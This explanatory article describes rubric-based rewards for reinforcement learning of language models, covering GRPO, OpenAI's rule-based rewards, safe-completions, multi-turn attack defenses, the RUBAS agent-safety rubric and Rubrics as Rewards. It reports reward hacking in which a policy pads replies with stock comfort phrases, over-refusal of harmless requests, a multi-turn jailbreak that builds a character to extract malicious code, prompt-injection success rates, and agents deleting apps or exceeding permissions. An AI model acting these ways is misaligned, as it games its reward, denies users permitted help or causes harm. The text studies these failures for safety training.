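# Using grading rubrics as judge criteria during reinforcement learning of language models

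## How a written rubric becomes a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, one language model grades another's outputs against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and the grades serve as the reward for training the model being graded. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a marker's own sense of quality into standards that other markers can apply. Developers use the method mainly for tasks that no simple program can grade, such as giving medical advice, writing long explanations or conversing in character. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in commercial developers' technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though companies often document the practice only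 partly.

### Policy, rollout, reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because those probabilities amount to a rule for what to write next. During training, the policy generates outputs, called rollouts, and each rollout receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

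A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows what other replies to the same prompt would have earned. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets this comparison from an extra network that estimates the expected reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an algorithm that does without the extra network: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For rollout i in a group of G, the advantage is

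Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation. A positive advantage marks a rollout that beat its group's average. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so when one bad sentence drags a reply below average, GRPO pushes down the probability of the good sentences along with it.

The update itself works token by token. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. GRPO adjusts the parameters to maximize the average over tokens of

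min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1. Once a token's probability has moved that far in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not increase the objective. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Neither formula depends on where the reward came from.

### Why developers turned to rubrics

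The reward for chatbots originally came from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps: developers train a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, then optimize the first model to earn high scores from the reward model. The preferences are usually choices between two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the chosen reply higher.

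Training a reward model on human comparisons works for almost any kind of text. However, Wolfe points out in the explanatory essay *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers need a large volume of comparisons and lose control over the criteria, because the standard is implicit in thousands of choices and nobody has written it down. The reward model may also learn the wrong standard. For example, if raters tended to choose longer replies, length alone can raise the score.

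In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing a final answer with the known one, or by running code against its tests, and returning 1 or 0. Wolfe credits such verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because a fixed check is harder to exploit than a learned score, so models can be trained against it for much longer. But an explanation of a diagnosis can't be checked against a single correct answer. Two excellent explanations may have almost no sentences in common, and one that gets the facts right may still give dangerous advice.

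A language model can grade such text when prompted. Researchers call this model a judge, though many papers use "verifier" or "grader". Developers can have the judge pick the better of two replies, rate a single reply on a scale such as 1 to 10, or compare it with a reference answer. Wolfe lists the known biases: judges tend to favor longer replies, replies in a particular position in the prompt, and text they wrote, and they grade poorly on problems they cannot solve. Asking only for a score from 1 to 10 adds another weakness, because the prompt doesn't define what a 7 requires.

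A rubric gives the judge a standard for scoring replies. Chen and colleagues distinguish a holistic judgment, which gives one overall score, from analytic criteria, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic criteria, which are yes-or-no questions. An atomic criterion might be whether the reply tells the patient to seek urgent care. Chen and colleagues want criteria to be explicit, organized, separable and independently checkable. These are aims, since in practice criteria overlap and some are vague.

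No single paper introduced rubrics as rewards. Wolfe describes a slow transition in which prompts for judges grew more detailed, first for testing finished models and later for training them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a progression in rewards from human preferences to exact matching for short answers, and then to rubrics for long ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places rubrics between human preferences and exact matching. It shows that exact matching is the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion, "matches the known answer", and a weight of 1.

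### Rules for every prompt, criteria for one

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) presented Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that answered factual questions. Its developers divided good conduct into 23 plain-language rules, asked human raters about each rule separately, and trained a rule model on their yes-or-no labels. During reinforcement learning, a reply's reward was a preference score plus the mean of its rule scores. Sparrow therefore had separate criteria and a formula for combining them, but people still had to label examples of rule-breaking before the rules could affect the reward.

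*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmfulness with labels from a model. The researchers wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the less harmful reply, the one more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". A model generated two replies to each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A separate feedback model received each pair with one randomly chosen principle, and the probabilities it assigned to the options "A" and "B" became the label. A preference model trained on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness then supplied the reward.

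The model that was given the principles never graded a rollout during reinforcement learning. The constitution influenced the policy through a learned score, so changing a principle meant producing new labels and training a new preference model. In rubric-based training, the judge receives the criteria with every rollout. A developer can therefore change the reward immediately by editing a criterion, and can see which criterion a reply failed. This requires at least one judge call for every rollout.

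Bai and colleagues also ran into reward hacking, a problem that rubric-based rewards share. A policy hacks its reward when it scores higher by exploiting flaws in the grading, without improving at what the reward should measure. When they trained for too long, their policy began to put stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of its replies to hostile prompts.

Anthropic's principles applied to every prompt, whereas a rubric may apply to only one. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior, P(R), which specifies the criteria that matter before the prompt is known. They describe a rubric for prompt x as a draw from P(R | x), the criteria that matter once x is known. For example, "avoid causing harm" can go in a constitution, but "mentions the patient's penicillin allergy" makes sense only for a conversation about a patient who has that allergy. Rubrics for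 a whole field, such as law or medicine, fall in between.

Hardly any system computes these probabilities, as Shan and Shao acknowledge. A person or a model writes one list of criteria, and training uses it. The notation is still useful because it presents that list as one guess at what matters for the prompt. Another careful author would have written a somewhat different list. Shan and Shao therefore interpret exploiting a rubric as overfitting to that guess.

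### From verdicts to one number

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, and a judge with a rubric returns several verdicts. The rule that combines them is the aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues give the common form. For a prompt x, a reply y and k criteria,

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Division by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when all weights are positive, so a prompt with five criteria and a prompt with twenty use the same scale. The version in Shan and Shao's survey is more general: each criterion may earn a graded score instead of a yes or no, and the weighted scores are added without the division.

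A fractional reward is the share of the rubric that the reply satisfies, with or without weights. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) counts every criterion equally. The main alternative is an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the reply meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.

Criteria that prohibit something need careful wording. If a criterion reads "gives a dosage" and has a positive weight, a "yes" from the judge raises the reward for a reply the developer wants to discourage. Gunjal and colleagues therefore phrase such criteria positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that a reply earns points by complying.

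### One training step in a museum

Suppose a museum of pharmacy wants a chatbot for its visitors. Before each conversation, the model receives instructions, called the system prompt, to act as a museum guide, keep each reply to at most 60 words and never give medical dosages. In turn 1, a visitor asks the guide to call her Ines and to tell her about a jar labeled "foxglove". After the guide answers, she asks in turn 2 how physicians used foxglove and how much they gave.

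The training prompt consists of the system prompt, the first exchange and the new question. The judge will grade only the reply to turn 2, using the earlier turns as context, which is called final-turn grading. The rubric has four criteria: the reply keeps the guide's persona (weight 2), stays within 60 words (weight 1), contains no dosage (weight 3) and addresses the visitor by name (weight 1). The first three restate the system prompt. The fourth comes from Ines's request in turn 1, so the judge needs to see that turn to check it.

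The policy now generates a group of rollouts, four in this example. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt, and DeepSeek's team sampled 64. Reply A tells Ines that physicians gave foxglove for dropsy and steers her away from asking how much. It is about 50 words long and in a guide's voice. Reply B is just as pleasant but also gives the daily dose. Reply C stays in role and gives no dose, but it is 95 words long and never uses her name. Reply D is short, safe and addressed to Ines, but it has the flat tone of an encyclopedia entry.

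For each reply, the training software sends the judge the conversation, the reply and the rubric, and requests a verdict on every criterion. The judge returns sixteen verdicts in total, whether the software makes four calls or sixteen.

| Reply | Persona (2) | Length (1) | No dosage (3) | Name (1) | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
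| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1.61 | 1 | 1.73 |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes | 4/7 | −1.15 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | yes | no | yes | no | 5/7 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes | 5/7 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |

The weights add up to 7, and reply B earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, so its reward is 4/7. The four fractional rewards average 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.156, so A's advantage is 0.25 / 0.156, or roughly 1.61. This standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, 4. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the policy-update step, notes that the estimate depends on this convention. Dividing by 3 would shrink A's advantage to 1.39 and B's to −0.99 but leave the order unchanged. GRPO then makes the tokens of reply A more likely, those of B much less likely, and those of C and D slightly less likely. The software repeats the procedure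 with the next prompts.

In this group the fractional reward does what the museum wants. But it gives B 4/7 even though B contains a dosage, the one thing the museum forbade outright. If B were instead grouped with three replies that give no dosage but drop the persona, run too long and leave out the name, each of those would score 3/7. B would then be the best of the four, with an advantage of 1.73, and GRPO would reinforce the dosage along with the rest of the reply. To rule this out, the developer would have to give the dosage criterion more weight than the other three combined, which means at least 5 if the weights are whole numbers. Persona, length and name would then together make up 4/9 of the reward.

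The all-or-nothing reward never rewards a reply that gives a dosage. It also gives B and C the same reward of 0, so a forbidden dosage and a forgotten name bring the same penalty of −0.58. If no reply in the group meets every criterion, all rewards and advantages are 0 and the group provides no training signal. (Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* put a small floor under the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Long rubrics make this common. If a policy met each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of its replies would pass a rubric of four criteria and about 1% would pass a rubric of twenty. With the twenty-criterion rubric, roughly five groups in six would contain no passing reply, even with 16 rollouts per prompt. Researchers have since compared aggregation rules in training runs on expert questions and on instruction-following.

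Both rules discard information about how a response failed. C and D fail in quite different ways but receive identical rewards, 5/7 each under one rule and 0 each under the other. A developer can look up the verdicts in the log, but the policy update uses only the reward.

The reward also depends on how the judge interprets the criteria. Suppose reply B mentions "a pinch of dried leaf", as an eighteenth-century physician might have prescribed. Whether that counts as a medical dosage is debatable. If the judge decides that it doesn't, only one of the sixteen verdicts changes, but B's fractional reward rises from 4/7 to 1 and its advantage from −1.15 to +1.00, so training makes the reply more likely instead of less likely.

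No criterion covers accuracy, either. Reply A could misdate the jar by a century, or claim that foxglove cures the plague, and still earn the full reward under both rules. Yang and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and earns full marks under a rubric that checks only the capital.

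## Prohibited content: OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI began grading replies against written criteria in its safety training when it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The method teaches a chatbot which requests to refuse and how to word the refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. It calls a criterion a "proposition" and the judge a "grader", but the procedure is close to later rubric training.

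Human labels had worked poorly for OpenAI in this area. In one experiment, annotators ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Principles like those in Constitutional AI were too loose, because "choose the less harmful reply" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Lilian Weng, one of the paper's authors, made the same point in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*, saying that people can't follow an instruction to pick the safer reply because "safe is subjective".

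### From a content policy to yes-or-no statements

The method starts from two documents. (Both have "policy" in their names, but neither is the policy in the sense of the model being trained.) The content policy sorts users' requests into categories. The version in the experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behavior policy then assigns one of three response types to each category:

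- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. It suits a request for malware.
- A soft refusal also declines, but acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help. It suits a request for methods of self-harm.
- Comply means answering as helpfully as possible.

Besides everyday questions, the third type includes borderline requests, such as translating a hateful text, summarizing a historical atrocity or labeling a post as sexual. Under the behavior policy, the model should comply with these requests. Without them, a model could learn to refuse anything that mentions a dangerous subject.

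Mu and colleagues wrote 21 propositions about replies, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides a response to at least some part of the request". Rules then sort replies into tiers according to which propositions are true. In simplified form:

| Tier | If the model should refuse | If the model should comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | refuses without judging the user | answers helpfully |
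| Less good | refuses but judges the user | answers unhelpfully |
| Unacceptable | answers | doesn't answer |

The reply "I can't help with that" is ideal for one category of request and unacceptable for the other, so the reward depends on categorizing the request correctly first. The actual system had five tiers, with separate ones for replies that make no sense in context and replies that contain disallowed content.

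An automatic classifier chose the column for each training prompt. Human labelers agreed with 90% of its hard-refusal labels and 96% of its soft-refusal labels, but only 85% of its comply labels. Where they disagreed, the reward would push the model toward the wrong kind of reply even if the judge assessed every proposition correctly.

### From probabilities to a reward

For each proposition, the judge receives the conversation, the reply, a description of the relevant rules and a few worked examples, with an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The software uses the probabilities the judge assigned to the two words, rather than the word it outputs, to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. This estimate, a number between 0 and 1, is called a feature.

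Each tier is also a feature, with a value calculated from the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives a probability of 0.9 that a reply refuses and 0.2 that it is judgmental, then under the simplified rules the ideal tier gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the less good tier gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The software then rescales the tiers so that they add up to 1. Counting both kinds of feature, there were 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for comply.

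The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where the φ are the features and the w their weights. R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model that learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, none of which involved unsafe requests. On its own, this reward model couldn't separate a perfect refusal from a reply containing the prohibited material.

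Later rubric authors usually choose their weights by hand. OpenAI fitted them to data. For every safety prompt, a model without safety training wrote four replies to order. For a request that called for a hard refusal, it wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one reply that gave the user what they wanted. Because each reply was made to a specification, its rank was known in advance, and no person had to compare anything. The fitting procedure then minimizes the average, over all pairs in which reply a ranks above reply b, of

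max(0, 1 + R_total(p, b) − R_total(p, a))

If the helpfulness model gives 2 points to bomb-making instructions and 0.5 to a plain refusal, the loss for that pair starts at 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. It reaches zero once the features put the refusal at least one point ahead, so the safety criteria change the total only about as much as the ranking requires. The helpfulness score still decides between two acceptable answers. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the tier weights by hand, at equal steps from 1 for ideal down to −1 for disallowed content. Models trained with these weights generally refused more harmless requests.

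### How well the judge graded

The training set contained about 6,700 safety-relevant conversations. People labeled only 518 replies, on which the researchers tested and reworded the judge's prompts. (Sparrow's developers had collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations.) Average accuracy on those 518 replies rose steeply with the size of the judge:

| Judge | Training compute relative to the largest | Average accuracy |
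|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.78% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.05% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.84% |
| Large (about the size of GPT-4) | 100% | 93.63% |

The averages hide large differences between judges on individual criteria. On whether a refusal contains anything beyond the refusal itself, the four judges scored 92%, 8%, 10% and 89%. Such extreme scores suggest that the smaller judges gave nearly the same answer every time, so their accuracy depended on how many labels happened to match it. Even the large judge, which recognized threatening language 99.6% of the time, correctly judged whether a reply was complete and accurate only 82.9% of the time, probably because that requires knowing the answer. Since the researchers tuned the prompts on the same replies they used to measure accuracy, accuracy on new ones may be somewhat lower.

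Mu and colleagues split the documents into propositions because they observed that language models were more accurate when answering a single narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating a reply against a long content and behavior policy. To give an overall rating, a judge has to find the applicable rule, notice every fault and decide how much each one matters. With propositions, the judge only has to notice the faults, while the classifier picks the rule and the fitted weights determine how much each fault matters. Narrow questions are also easier to fix. If the judge keeps missing sarcastic insults, a developer can rewrite one prompt and check it against the labeled replies the same day.

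The judge was a helpful-only model, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse. It labeled disallowed content more precisely than the alternatives, probably because safety training makes a model wary of a subject such as bombs, while the judge has to distinguish replies that merely discuss bombs from replies that explain how to build them.

Training with a larger judge model reduced unnecessary refusals and left safety about the same. With a small judge, the trained model mostly learned to refuse, and its refusals were well styled.

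### Why over-refusal has to count

OpenAI's comparison model, trained on human safety labels, at first got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, because the labels included too few bad refusals. Annotators had rated several replies to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a low-rated refusal among their replies. The reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model learned to give refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety labels made up just 1% of that data. Mu and colleagues added bad refusals to the harmless prompts and retrained the comparison model.

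A safety score alone would have ranked the first version best. Mu and colleagues therefore combined S, the share of replies without disallowed content, and U, the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse, into an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean, 2SU / (S + U), which stays close to the lower of the two. A model that refuses everything has S = 100% and U = 0, so its F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%.

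Researchers on the team graded replies from three models without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | S | U | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety labels | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

Even after the repair, the model trained on human labels refused about one harmless request in seven. In one sample, it declined to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Rule-based rewards removed most of these refusals but led to a few unsafe replies.

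The lead over the helpfulness-only model is less secure. It amounts to 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. That model's 95.8 also makes it look safer than it was, because S counts replies to all prompts and four-fifths of the prompts in this test were harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the same judge found only 69% of its replies free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for human labels. Rule-based rewards clearly made the model safer, then, but a developer who cared only about dangerous requests would have picked the human labels. (The WildChat percentages come from the propositions used in training, so they may repeat the judge's mistakes. Two other automatic classifiers ranked the models in the same order.)

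OpenAI graded only the model's reply to the user's last message in each training conversation. This can handle a long manipulation that ends in an openly harmful request. In one test, a user spent many turns building up a character named Anarchy and then asked for malicious code disguised as a website. The helpfulness-only model wrote it, and the one trained with rule-based rewards refused. But no reward covered the earlier replies, and a user who collects a dangerous recipe one harmless-looking ingredient at a time may never make an openly harmful request.

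### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI's next method, described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), taught reasoning models the text of the safety specifications so that they could consult the rules before answering. A judge model scored the answers against the specifications, as BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains.

For GPT-5, the company gave up the sharp line between refusing and complying. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the trouble with that line in a question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused when the request sounded blunt and gave full specifications when it sounded like an engineering exercise, although both versions asked for the same information. The new reward depends less on guessing the user's intent:

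r = h · s

Here s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and h is the reply's helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An informative refusal that offers safe alternatives can have a high h.

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. In a sum, other merits could outweigh the violation, as with the museum guide's forbidden dosage. Multiplication can still favor an answer with a mild violation, since a complete answer with s = 0.7 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe one with h = 0.6.

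OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one with the new reward. Outside reviewers, who did not have the content policy, rated 90% of the new-reward model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the new-reward model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. On openly malicious requests, an automatic grader rated it slightly less safe, though its failures were milder. Both h and s still depend only on the prompt and the final response.

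A game studio or a children's publisher would write different content policies from OpenAI's. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a reward model that scores the last reply in a conversation against whatever safety rules a developer supplies. In part of the training data, they paired each conversation with a stricter and a more lenient version of a rule, so that the model learned to give a higher safety score under the lenient one.

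Jiang and colleagues then used their reward model to train a small Mistral model on sets of rules that were new to the reward model. With an Arab publisher's rules, the trained model scored 0.766 for safety and 4.750 for helpfulness. Using a general-purpose Llama model as the judge instead produced a safer but less helpful model, which scored 0.916 and 3.800. On Jiang and colleagues' combined measure, safety multiplied by helpfulness, their own model scored higher, at 3.603 to 3.475. A publisher that worries mainly about violations might well choose the model trained with the Llama judge.

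Another of their tests shows how closely such a judge follows the document it is given. The reward model flagged 84% of the replies as unsafe when each broke exactly one rule. It still flagged about 72% after they deleted that rule, but only around 14% after they replaced it with an explicit permission. The reward model had evidently learned a concept of harm in training and applied it where the document had no relevant rule, so developers who want to allow something need to permit it explicitly.

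### Attacks spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the user hides a harmful request by spreading it across messages that each look innocent. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models against such attacks. At each turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, states a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then replies. A judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the last reply fulfills a harmful request. In a harmful conversation, the model earns a reward of 1 for refusing or redirecting, and in a harmless one it earns 1 only for helping. Half of the training conversations were harmless.

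On five sets of multi-turn attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 92.9% for Llama 3.1 and from 46.1% to 87.6% for Qwen3. Over-refusal also rose, from 10.0% to 21.6% for Llama and from 7.2% to 16.8% for Qwen on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. An F1 score like OpenAI's would have reflected both the gain in safety and the rise in over-refusal.

Ma and colleagues also found that spreading the reward over every turn made the model less safe, although this seems a natural remedy for a breach that builds up gradually. Most turns in an attack are easy to answer well, and a model that earns credit for each of them becomes more compliant. When they rewarded only the final turn and set a single length limit for the whole conversation, the model padded its early replies until no room remained for the dangerous one. Setting a limit for each turn prevented this.

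The second version of the reward used a program instead of a judge to compare the model's written decision with the correct one. This was possible because every training conversation was based on a request already known to be harmful or harmless. The program worked better than the judge for Qwen (93.4% safe), though with more over-refusal, and slightly worse for Llama (90.4%). Ma and colleagues had reason to want an alternative to a judge, because the safety judges they compared agreed only moderately on individual replies.

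In both versions, the attacker's messages followed a fixed script that ended with the dangerous request. Neither reward penalizes a model for revealing most of the answer by turn 3.

### RUBAS: grading what an agent does

An agent, a language model that can operate software tools, may cause harm before it writes a final reply. It can delete the files first and apologize afterwards. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, therefore grade the entire trajectory, meaning every tool call, the inputs to each call and the closing message. Their rubric has four dimensions:

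- Tool-use safety covers which tools the agent calls, how often and in what order.
- Argument safety covers what it passes to them, such as a password or an excessive payment.
- Response safety covers the final message.
- Helpfulness covers whether the agent completed a legitimate task.

GPT-5.1 wrote the training tasks and a separate rubric for each. Every criterion is a yes-or-no check, and the weighted share of criteria met, p, becomes a dimension score of 2p − 1, between −1 and 1. The total is the weighted average of the dimensions, with fixed weights for each kind of task:

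| Dimension | Harmful task | Sensitive task | Benign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

An agent that refuses a harmful request without using a tool and meets every criterion gets a reward of 1. An agent that fails all the tool-use criteria but passes the others gets (−3 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 6 = 0, even though it politely refuses at the end.

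Ordinary code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a judge model, Qwen3Guard, decides. Code is consistent but literal. GPT-5.1 is instructed not to forbid a word like "drugs", which could appear in a proper refusal, and to write patterns that match only concrete harmful details, such as an exact command. These patterns can miss a harmful answer that is worded unexpectedly.

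Loye and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 2,353 tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign). Each group had eight rollouts of up to four turns. They applied a fixed penalty of 0.6 if the agent left out its reasoning before the final message, since models could otherwise skip it as a shortcut to a safe-looking result. The risk score below is an average over four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. The simple rule is a baseline that checks only whether the agent refused, whether it called a tool and whether that tool was safe.

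| Model | Risk before | Risk with simple rule | Risk with RUBAS | Tool-use ability before | Tool-use ability with RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | training failed | 28.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% |

The rubric made a large difference on the smallest model. On Qwen3-14B, three crude checks worked almost as well as the full rubric. Direct prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the agent's prompt, still succeeded against that model in 78% of cases. GLM-4.7-Flash stopped producing usable tool calls under the simple rule but not under the rubric, which suggests that more detailed rewards at least made training more stable.

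Removing only the response safety dimension lowered the safety score by 12.0 points, and removing only tool-use safety lowered it by 5.7. Removing only argument safety raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered tool-use ability by 3.8.

Loye and colleagues also checked the rubrics on 200 tasks. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed by 0.115 on average from scores from human-corrected versions, which were usually stricter. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks again, the scores differed by 0.120, so random variation between its attempts affected scores about as much as human correction did.

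One of their examples shows that such grading doesn't check why an agent acts cautiously. A user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a phone. Agents trained with the simple rule delete two apps, including one for a bank, whereas the RUBAS agent asks which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues present this as recognizing a risk, but the agent's printed reasoning doesn't mention one. It asks because it wrongly believes that no tool can show how much space the apps take up. A check on tool calls rewards the caution whether or not the agent recognized a risk, and the same training might not have stopped it from deleting apps if it had understood its tools.

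However, safety training doesn't have to make an agent less useful. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents worked under stated permissions, and a program deducted reward whenever they exceeded them. With tight permissions, the trained agents completed the task safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% before training. Agents that received the same written permissions but were rewarded only for finishing the task completed it safely in 25.0% of attempts.

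## Rubrics written for each question: Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI's propositions about apologies and judgmental language apply to any refusal, but expert questions need their own criteria. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had stronger models write criteria for each of about 41,000 questions in medicine and science. They then trained a small model using the resulting scores as rewards. They call the method Rubrics as Rewards.

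### Writing a rubric from a reference answer

GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. For each question, the writer model received a reference answer from the dataset, which stood in for expert advice, and instructions to produce 7 to 20 criteria. The average was 7.5, so most rubrics stayed near the minimum. The writer also labeled every criterion, and each label had a fixed weight:

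| Label | Meaning | Weight | Share of medical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | a critical fact or safety check; without it the response is invalid | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | key reasoning or completeness | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | helpful style or extra depth | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | a mistake or omission common on this question | 0.9 | 13.1% |

One question asks how much bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two Essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq), three Important ones (explaining the partial dose, showing the calculation and using the patient's data), one Optional one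 (interpreting the base deficit) and one Pitfall (the risk of overcorrection).

The weights add up to 5.3, so a reply that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, even though the Essential label means that a response missing that item is invalid. The rubric also relies on the reference answer's judgment, so a physician who argued for a somewhat different starting dose would lose the same point as one who made a dangerous error. No criterion covers the cause of the acidosis or patient monitoring during treatment.

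Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so a reply earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. However, they told the medical rubric writer to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give them negative weights. The bicarbonate pitfall follows these instructions and begins "Does not mention the risks", so a "yes" means the reply has a fault. A pitfall in the paper's science example states what the answer "must not" assume, so a "yes" there means the reply avoided the mistake. Both pitfalls have a weight of −1 in the printed rubrics. If the bicarbonate pitfall reached the judge unchanged with a weight of +0.9, a reply would earn 17% of the total reward for ignoring the danger. Gunjal and colleagues don't describe a step that rewrites the pitfalls.

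Later papers handle this explicitly. *RAR^2* (2026) allows negative weights but divides the score by the sum of the positive weights only, so a faultless reply still earns 1. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, words each pitfall as something to avoid. A confirmed violation cancels the credit for the answer and for all the other criteria.

### One verdict per criterion or one score for the whole rubric

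Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. Explicit aggregation computes the weighted fractional reward from a separate verdict on each criterion. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the question, the reply and the whole rubric and gives one whole-number score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The prompt instructs the judge to consider all the criteria together but doesn't specify how much each label should count.

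With 7.5 criteria and 16 rollouts per question, implicit aggregation takes 16 judge calls, while explicit aggregation takes about 120 if each verdict needs its own call. With implicit aggregation, the judge can also reject a whole answer because of a dangerous dose, which a weighted sum cannot do. But a developer can't tell from a score of 6 which criteria the reply failed, and because there are only ten possible scores, some of the 16 rollouts must tie.

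Implicit aggregation produced the best models overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to developers.

### Training and results

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote 16 rollouts per question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy over 300 training steps. For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with three other rewards:

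- a direct score from 1 to 10, with no rubric
- a score from 1 to 10 for how well the reply compares with the reference answer
- a fixed list of four general criteria, such as whether the reply is correct and concise

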